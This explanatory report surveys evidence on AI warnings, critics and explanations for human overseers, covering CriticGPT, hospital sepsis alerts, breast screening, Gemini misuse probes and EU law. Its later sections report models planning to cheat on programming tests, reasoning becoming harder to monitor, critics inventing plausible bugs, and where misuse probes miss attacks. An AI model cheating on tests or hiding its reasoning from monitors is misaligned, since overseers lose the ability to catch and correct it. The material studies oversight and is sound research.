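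In the experiment, 272 people judged whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and job. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it was right in about 80% of new cases. Behzad and colleagues trained a separate tree on the model's mistakes to predict whether the model was right. This tree had 517 nodes and was only 66% accurate. The researchers thought it would overwhelm people, so they showed participants only a number labelled as the AI's accuracy for similar individuals. The experiment therefore tested the tree as a warning, but not whether its questions would help as an explanation.

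| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Answer and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy, and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The ordinary confidence score worked at least as well as the tree, but the difference between the two groups is too small to favour either. Both groups also did slightly better than the 80% they would have got by accepting every answer. Few groups in the experiments with explanations did that. Practice may have helped them, because they learned after every case whether they had been right, and a loan officer often can't find that out.

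Each person judged 40 cases, and the AI was wrong about eight. The researchers chose four wrong answers for which the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, as they should be, and four for which both were above 80%, which was falsely reassuring. The table compares people's odds of accepting the AI's answer with the odds for people who saw only the answer.

| Extra information | AI right | AI wrong, low number | AI wrong, high number |
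|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 2.1 times | 0.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 times | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

Suppose a person with no extra information would accept 80% of wrong answers. If shown a low accuracy for similar people, the same person would accept about 69%, and if shown a high one, about 88%. People caught more of the errors shown with a low accuracy and fewer of those shown with a high one. Over all eight errors, neither number significantly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and scores improved mainly because people accepted more right answers.

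This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a warning can make people worse at catching the errors it misses. It comes from a display that reassured people about some cases and raised doubts about others. A mark that appears only on doubtful files might have a weaker effect, though the programmers' comments suggest that people also draw conclusions from its absence. The harm depends on how many errors the warning system misses. Behzad and colleagues fixed this at half of the errors, and with a better system the extra errors that people caught could easily outnumber the extra ones they let through.

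According to Blanchard and colleagues, when Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, people became better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task. These warnings are targeted, in that somebody must first discover and describe each weakness.

### Reasons for doubt

A warning can include the reason for the model's uncertainty as well as a score. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people who checked factual claims with an AI system. Each person saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The screen showed the system's verdict, true or false, and its certainty as a percentage. People could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on, and then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

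One group also read an explanation of the verdict, which summarised the documents' evidence for or against the claim. Another group read an explanation of the uncertainty, which quoted passages that agreed or conflicted and described how each had raised or lowered the system's certainty. A third group read neither. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints the same experiment as a chapter, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

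| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Warren and colleagues expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. People who read them relied on the fewest wrong verdicts, but also on the fewest right ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. Every group already had the certainty score, so the experiment tests fairly directly whether adding reasons improves a warning, and it gives no good evidence that it does.

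Poor explanations may be part of the cause. The system was only 31% certain that the windmill claim was false. Its explanation correctly cited a passage that contradicted the claim, but it also gave as a reason for doubt that the claim and a document used similar words for the energy needed to build a windmill. Some participants found such explanations contradictory and confusing. A clearer account of what the documents disagreed about might have worked better.

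People who were given an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, even though learning that the evidence conflicts ought to be a good reason to read it. Their decisions weren't noticeably worse. Either the explanations contained enough of the evidence, or people had opened the documents that mattered. Explanations that leave out something important may lead to worse decisions, because a person who reads only the explanation can't discover what is missing from it.

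People also responded to the certainty score, using 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. This couldn't help them in this experiment, because the researchers had made the system right equally often at both levels. Even so, people used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. Participants cited the documents most often as the basis for their decisions, which fits the previous section's argument that people benefit from whatever makes an answer easy to check. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

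Almost everyone opened at least one document during the experiment. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. The documents here were one click away in the same window. Participants also had nothing else to do and only eight decisions to make, with up to five minutes for each. A bank could apply this by putting the applicant's payslip beside the warning instead of in another system.

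The experiment's design limits what it can show about catching errors, because a person who chose to do more research counted as having rejected the verdict, even if they had no idea what was wrong with it. Doing more research is sensible for a fact-checker with time to spare, but a loan officer who refers too many files only moves the work to someone else.

### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads another model's output and writes comments on what may be wrong with it. Each comment gives a warning and a reason, which concerns the output and not the model that produced it. In one example from OpenAI, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's address began with those characters. The critic warned that somebody could bypass this check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer can confirm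 the flaw by reading one line of code, without knowing why ChatGPT wrote it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. Because the researchers knew where the inserted bugs were, they could count how many a critic or a person found.

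The contractors who reviewed code for comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, and partly to the difficulty of the bugs and the contractors' limited knowledge of particular software libraries. They believe some people could outperform the models, but the contractors were typical of those OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

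The AI critics also reported bugs that didn't exist and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and an invented one. OpenAI could adjust the length of the critiques to trade misses against false alarms, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best. This trade-off is harder than usual because a false alarm now comes with a plausible argument. The researchers warn that invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

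Some contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a draft and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. The results for code whose errors people had already detected were roughly as follows:

| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | Between the two |

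People with the critic covered the serious problems much better than people alone, but they covered no more of them than the critic did by itself. They mainly removed the critic's bad comments, and less often added comments of their own. The contractors therefore filtered out false alarms well but gave little protection against problems the critic missed.

This doesn't show that the critic distracted contractors from errors they would have found. Contractors working alone found fewer problems, and most of those may already have been on the critic's list. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how often people find bugs the critic misses when they have its comments and when they don't. McAleese and colleagues do not report that comparison. A bank that wanted to guard against problems the critic misses could ask officers to write down their own concerns before seeing the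 critic's, although this would take more time.

Critics can comment on anything, which is one advantage they have over warnings built for particular faults. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated flawless, from a wide range of tasks, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless.

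A critic trained almost entirely on code had therefore directed people to other kinds of faults, which gives some hope that critics can help people catch unforeseen failures. The comparison exaggerates how much the critic improved reviewing, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had singled out. The critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers to lower a rating too far. About three-quarters of the critic's objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so a busy overseer might be tempted to stop reading them.

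CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so the study's counts are a poor guide to how many bugs a current critic would find or invent. The code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate errors spread across many parts of a program, which are harder to describe in a comment on one passage. They measured the quality of critiques but did not test whether anyone then repaired the code correctly.

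How much people contribute may also depend on the task. In the search for saboteurs described earlier, the human auditor used the AI agent's own scores to catch two saboteurs that the agent had missed. The contractors reviewing code, by contrast, often lacked the knowledge to find the bugs themselves. As critics improve, more overseers may be in the contractors' position, and a reviewer who can't tell a subtle bug from an invented one may delete the most important comment.

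## Warning systems in use in hospitals and AI companies

Hospitals and AI companies run warning systems on thousands or millions of cases. Their records show what short experiments miss, such as how many warnings staff receive, how many they stop answering, and what happens when patients, users or software change. But these records rarely show what caused a result, because few organisations decide at random who gets the warnings. If deaths fall after a hospital installs an alert, the alert may have helped, or the hospital may have retrained its nurses in the same month. Most of the evidence in this section concerns checking single cases, though some is also relevant to a hospital deciding whether to approve a model.

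### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, so many American hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk from the medical record and alerts staff when the risk is high.

One of the most widely used tools for predicting sepsis comes from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software. Its first version gave every patient a new score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The tool flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of those. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would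 have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one such case.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival to Epic's warning system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of its alerts, and on 73% within three hours. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023.

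| | Epic, first version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits screened | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| Visits that involved sepsis | 7% | 2% |
| Visits flagged | 18% | 7% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 82% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 25% |
| Alerts that staff responded to | 13% (one health system, 2023) | 89% |

The results can't be compared directly, although those for TREWS look far better, because the studies defined sepsis differently. The definition matters a great deal. Epic had reported much better results for its own tool when it used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. TREWS also sent alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which made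 sepsis easier to recognise.

The low response to Epic's alerts is probably due to workload and alert fatigue, in which staff who get many false alerts stop responding. Even the clinicians who used TREWS were less likely to respond in time when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

Clinicians who respond to an alert can also misjudge it. They confirmed 71% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated for patients who had sepsis by the study's definition, and did not confirm the other 29%. They were more likely to dismiss a correct alert in the evening or at night, or if the patient lacked typical symptoms. Alerts could be most valuable for patients without typical symptoms, because a doctor is less likely to notice their sepsis unaided. Clinicians also confirmed about 5,300 alerts for patients who did not meet the study's definition. Some of these may have been cases of overreliance,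 but the definition could also have missed some real cases of sepsis.

The best-known evidence that TREWS saves lives comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups. However, quick confirmation was not assigned at random. It may mean that the ward was quiet or that the patient's sepsis was obvious. Either could affect survival, and adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured.

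A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death in emergency departments that used sepsis alerts. This suggests that alerts may help, but hospitals often install them as part of a wider effort to improve sepsis care, and the pooled figure doesn't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the other changes.

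### Why Epic's first version did poorly

Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so their orders could raise a patient's score. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. It concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion instead of the illness.

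An explanation would have helped a hospital committee. If its members had known that antibiotic orders raised the score, they could have asked whether doctors would learn anything new from the alert. They would not have needed a complete account of the model. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It was simple enough to read, but hospitals could not see how it worked because it was proprietary.

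The investigator behind the Michigan study similarly told ContagionLive that people need to understand the inner workings of such tools better (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, 2021). But his team found the poor performance by comparing scores with patients' outcomes, which required no knowledge of those workings. Understanding the inputs is more useful for working out why an alert fails and how to fix it.

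One hospital's results may not apply to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC at Michigan was 0.63.

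### Epic's second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the original and updated versions of the model on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The updated version did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the score threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

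| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case that began within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first row shows why a hospital can't copy another hospital's alert settings. If Michigan had waited for a score of 37, as Emory did, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The new model did worse at the two sites that treat only the most complex patients, perhaps because sepsis that begins in the hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival.

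The exclusions in the last row make the results look better than a doctor would find them. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. The alert can't help these patients, and if they count as misses, it caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

Most alerts are still false. Hospitals can send fewer alerts by silencing further ones about the same patient for eight hours, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate. Wong and colleagues recommend that nurses, or staff in team meetings, sort true alerts from false ones, which takes staff time.

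Their test also has a problem that is hard to avoid with a system already in use. They identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, but an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which then count as evidence that the alert was right. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals installed the new model, which suggests this effect was small. The study did not measure whether the new alerts saved lives.

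### What clinicians wanted to know

Henry and colleagues, some of whom had worked on TREWS, interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used it for at least six months. None fully understood the machine learning behind it. Some believed it checked whether measurements crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's old alert had done. TREWS actually combined the patient's history and condition into a single score.

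This didn't seem to trouble the clinicians, who did not think that understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decision. One doctor thought it would be "more than enough" for clinicians to know that the tool used machine learning and data mining. They described TREWS as a second pair of eyes that flagged patients for them to examine before they made their own decisions. That resembles the maze in the previous experiments, where people benefited from an answer they could easily check.

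The alerts came with a partial explanation. TREWS listed the measurements it had used and put a star beside the most important ones, which it found by replacing each value with the population average and measuring how much the risk score changed. Clinicians had little time to explore this feature. The interviews can't show whether the stars improved decisions, because every user had them.

Clinicians instead wanted evidence that the system was reliable. One emergency doctor asked which patients the developers had used to build and test it, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. Others relied on a colleague's recommendation or learned from experience when to trust it. All of this information is about the warning system in general, and a hospital can provide it without explaining any single alert.

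Clinicians were more reluctant to act on an alert if they couldn't see any symptoms. Before acting on such an alert, they would want evidence from clinical trials, or experience of patients who turned out to have sepsis after somebody dismissed the alert. The developers responded by delaying alerts until there were signs a clinician could verify. The delay probably increased trust, but it also reduced the advantage of predicting sepsis early.

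Several clinicians feared that colleagues would rely on the tool and stop assessing patients, and one had seen this happen. Some also worried that regulators would use such systems to impose standard treatment when the doctor disagreed. The interviews took place at a single hospital, where the system was popular, and are better evidence of why people accept alerts than of whether the alerts catch errors.

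### Breast screening with a risk score

Unlike the sepsis studies, the Swedish MASAI trial was randomized. It assigned about 106,000 women either to the standard procedure in Sweden, in which two radiologists read every breast scan, or to one in which an AI program first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Hernström and colleagues published the screening results in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

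| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women wrongly called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are therefore an important check, because finding only harmless extra cancers would not reduce them. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial is good evidence that the new procedure did not miss many more cancers, but not that it missed fewer.

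The score showed radiologists how suspicious a scan was, and on higher-scoring scans the program also marked the suspicious areas. The program did not explain what made an area look like cancer, but a radiologist could examine the marked tissue and form an opinion without knowing this. The result is strong evidence that a warning with little explanation can direct specialists' attention well. However, the trial tested the score, the marks and the new division of work together, so it can't show how much each contributed or whether a fuller explanation would have helped.

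### Google DeepMind's misuse probes

AI companies also monitor what people ask their models to do. A company can have a second language model read every request, but this may double its costs. Probes are much cheaper because they use the internal activity that the main model produces anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

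The probe and a costlier classifier can share the work. The classifier is a language model with instructions to judge whether a request is harmful, and the two operate as follows:

1. The probe gives the request a score.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the system treats the request as harmless.
3. If the score is above a higher threshold, the system treats it as an attack and can stop Gemini from answering normally.
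4. If the score lies between the thresholds, the classifier reads the request and decides.

This works like referring uncertain loan decisions to an officer, so the classifier never sees an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short texts and then tested them on very long ones, including requests hidden among hundreds of thousands of words and symbols of ordinary code. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores, which fails badly on such inputs. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that each score +8, and the other 900,000 tokens each score −1. The average is about −1, so the probe treats the input as harmless.

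The redesigned probe slides a window of ten tokens along the text, calculates a weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest result. In the example, a window inside the attack scores +8, however much code surrounds it. But taking the highest score creates a different problem, because a long input gives the probe many more chances to make a mistake. If each of 900,000 windows had an independent one-in-a-million chance of looking harmful by accident, the probe would flag about 59% of harmless inputs of that length. One of the designs that the researchers tried flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The version they selected avoided most of these false alarms:

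| | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, ordinary long requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Earlier probe that weights tokens by importance | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

A test on short requests alone would have almost entirely missed the problem, since the earlier probe missed only 10% of attacks in them. To fix the probe, the researchers needed to understand how it combined its scores, but not why Gemini would help with a cyberattack. Training a probe on long inputs instead gave a similar overall error rate but was 22 times as expensive.

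The redesigned probe is less reliable when harmless and harmful requests look alike. It flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions, such as requests to explain a famous data breach, and 11.5% of longer conversations about security that stayed harmless. It missed 26% of conversations that began innocently and gradually became malicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of these but wrongly flagged more of the legitimate questions and harmless conversations.

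To combine these figures into one error rate, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and false alarms would otherwise far outnumber them. The selected probe had an overall error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another of their probes had an error rate of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro, although the researchers write that it outperformed all the language models.

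The main advantage of probes is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Using the probe for most requests and sending 8% to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although these estimates are very uncertain. The rates also come from test collections, some of them artificial, and may differ for the public's requests to Gemini. People who try to evade any of these kinds of monitor can often do so.

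A probe's score can be enough for Google to stop a dangerous answer, but a person whose request is blocked can't tell from the score what was wrong with the request. An employee who reviews a disputed decision would have to read the request and judge it independently.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

OpenAI also gets warnings from the reasoning that its models write before they answer or act. A second model checks this reasoning for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. Such a monitor can give a reviewer the passage that caused the alarm as well as a score, though the passage may leave out much of what caused the model's behaviour.

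This kind of warning depends on models continuing to write down what they are thinking. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A company can monitor as many conversations as before and still catch fewer problems, so the share of conversations monitored is a poor measure of protection. The company needs to test how many known cases of misconduct the monitor catches, and repeat the test for each new model. Hospitals that use Epic's sepsis alert face a similar problem when they move to a new version, but they can compare its scores with what later happened to patients. An AI company may have no comparable record of a deceptive plan that a model never wrote down.

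### The industry panel's arguments

Many people who work with AI in business are less willing than the TREWS clinicians to do without explanations. For *AI Explainability* (2025), MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 30 experts whether they agreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. About 77% disagreed.

The organisers chose the panel members, so this was not a representative survey, and the members disagreed for different reasons. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank argued that people who don't know how a system reaches its conclusions will end up rubber-stamping them. Richard Benjamins of RAIght.ai thought it unprofessional for a doctor to accept an AI system's diagnosis without understanding the reason for it, since such systems make mistakes. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW pointed out that developers need explanations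 to find faults and regulators need them to check compliance. Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology group e& said explanations also let people challenge decisions that affect them, a purpose they serve even if the overseer never makes a mistake.

The TREWS records are evidence against the first of these arguments, at least in its general form. Clinicians who knew little about the model confirmed only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so they did not simply agree with it. But a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to examine a patient, whereas Benjamins described a diagnosis that the doctor would have to accept or reject. A doctor who can't check a diagnosis independently has a much stronger reason to ask how the system reached it.

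Other panellists doubted that explanations are always possible. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy" because the most advanced systems have become too complex. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute wanted overseers to understand how a system makes decisions, but accepted that this is sometimes impossible. They must then rely on strong oversight and subject knowledge, she said. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank objected to treating explainability as a single thing, and wanted organisations to specify what they need to explain, to whom and why.

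The article recommends that organisations provide evidence for and against each result, confidence scores, and flags for cases that need more attention. It also recommends comparing how often people reject a system's outputs in practice with how often they did so in testing. A hospital could use this comparison to look for alert fatigue. If nurses rejected 60% of alerts during a trial and 95% a year later, the alerts may have become less accurate, or the nurses may have stopped reading them. The hospital would have to review a sample of the rejected alerts to find out which.

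## What law and ethics require for people affected by a decision

A warning can prompt a loan officer to reopen a refused application without giving the applicant grounds to contest the decision. If she learned that the bank's warning system had flagged her refusal, she would have good reason to ask for another review, but she wouldn't know whether to send a payslip, correct a mistake in her records or argue that her postcode shouldn't count. European law entitles many people in her position to an explanation, though not to a complete account of the model.

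### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can find out about such decisions.

The customer, whom the judgment calls CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose how the assessment worked. The company went to court. It had already given CK a score and said that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting", and it claimed that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything more. In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this information did not enable her to understand the score. The company provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna,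 which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision.

There were also clear signs that the information was wrong. The score CK received showed very good credit, yet she had been refused a €10 contract because of the actual assessment.

The court that heard her challenge appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included:

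- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Austrian court feared that without such a check, any company could give people incorrect information. It asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires, whether the recipient must be able to verify it, and what happens when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

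### Meaningful information

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in the light of Article 22, which lets people express their view of certain fully automated decisions and contest them. The court reasoned that people can't make full use of those rights unless they understand the reasons for a decision, and concluded that they have "a genuine right to an explanation". A warning of likely failure would not satisfy this right on its own, because it gives no reasons for the decision.

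The judges also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank that published every parameter of its loan model and nothing else would therefore break the law, even though its explanation would be complete in one of the senses described earlier. The model's complexity wouldn't excuse the bank from explaining it either.

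A company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the person must also be able to understand how the company used the data. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

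The judgment is therefore stricter about soundness than about completeness. An explanation can leave out most of the calculation, but it must describe the one the company actually used. If the score CK received was calculated differently from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

A counterfactual explanation alone could be a poor basis for challenging a decision. A loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan knows what to aim for, but not that the model also used her postcode. If the bank must tell her which data it used, she can object to the use of her postcode, though she may not know how much it affected the decision.

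The ruling also gives CK only limited means of checking what the company tells her. She can verify her own personal data, but the judges did not adopt the expert's proposal that she should see a year of scores. They held that EU law rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. If the company claims that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must instead give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she may see. An official may therefore examine a much fuller account than the customer receives, which is sensible if the official has the expertise to check it.

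These rights mainly apply to decisions a machine makes alone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same court interpreted this condition broadly. As the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. A bank can't avoid the rule by having an officer approve whatever the model recommends. But if the bank improves its oversight so that the officer reaches an independent decision, the applicant may have a weaker claim to an explanation under this part of the GDPR.

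### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person helps make. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

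The bank could explain that the model gave the applicant a score of 0.38, that a warning system flagged the refusal, and that an officer upheld it because of her three outstanding loans. The warning belongs in this explanation because it is part of the AI's role in the decision. But the applicant can dispute only the officer's reason, perhaps by showing that she has repaid one of the loans.

Article 86 covers listed uses such as credit assessment and recruitment. It generally doesn't cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device, so a patient whose doctor relied on such a device would usually have to seek an explanation under other laws.

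Articles 13 and 14 concern the organisations that use high-risk systems and the people who oversee them. Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must describe its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that overseers can:

- understand what the system can and can't do;
- detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
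- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available tools;
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Warnings could help an overseer detect anomalies, but the overseer also needs enough information to interpret an output and decide whether to override it. Much of this information is about the system in general, like the track record that clinicians wanted for sepsis alerts. Neither article requires a full account of the model's internal computations.

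Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to high-risk systems, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will apply to uses such as employment and credit assessment from 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. They will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

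It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, delays three sections of the Act's Chapter III, including Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. However, the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them is in one of the delayed sections, so a bank could argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it until December 2027. Until a court or the legislature settles the point, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

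### Explanations for overseers and for applicants

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), cited earlier, distinguishes the needs of overseers from those of affected people. It is not meant to interpret the law. It criticises the assumption that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight. Explanations usually describe how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal that it is unsuited to an unusual case, where an overseer is most needed. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model look legitimate.

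The guidance supports this with a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. In many of the experiments described earlier, explanations also did little to help people catch errors.

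But under the same guidance, organisations should give affected people explanations that let them understand, review and challenge decisions. The guidance also recommends explainable systems for overseers and, like Rudin, cites clear advantages of models that people can read directly. These recommendations are compatible with its criticism if explanations are useful but can't be relied on to expose a model's weaknesses. A bank could reasonably give the applicant a more detailed explanation than the officer sees during a first check.

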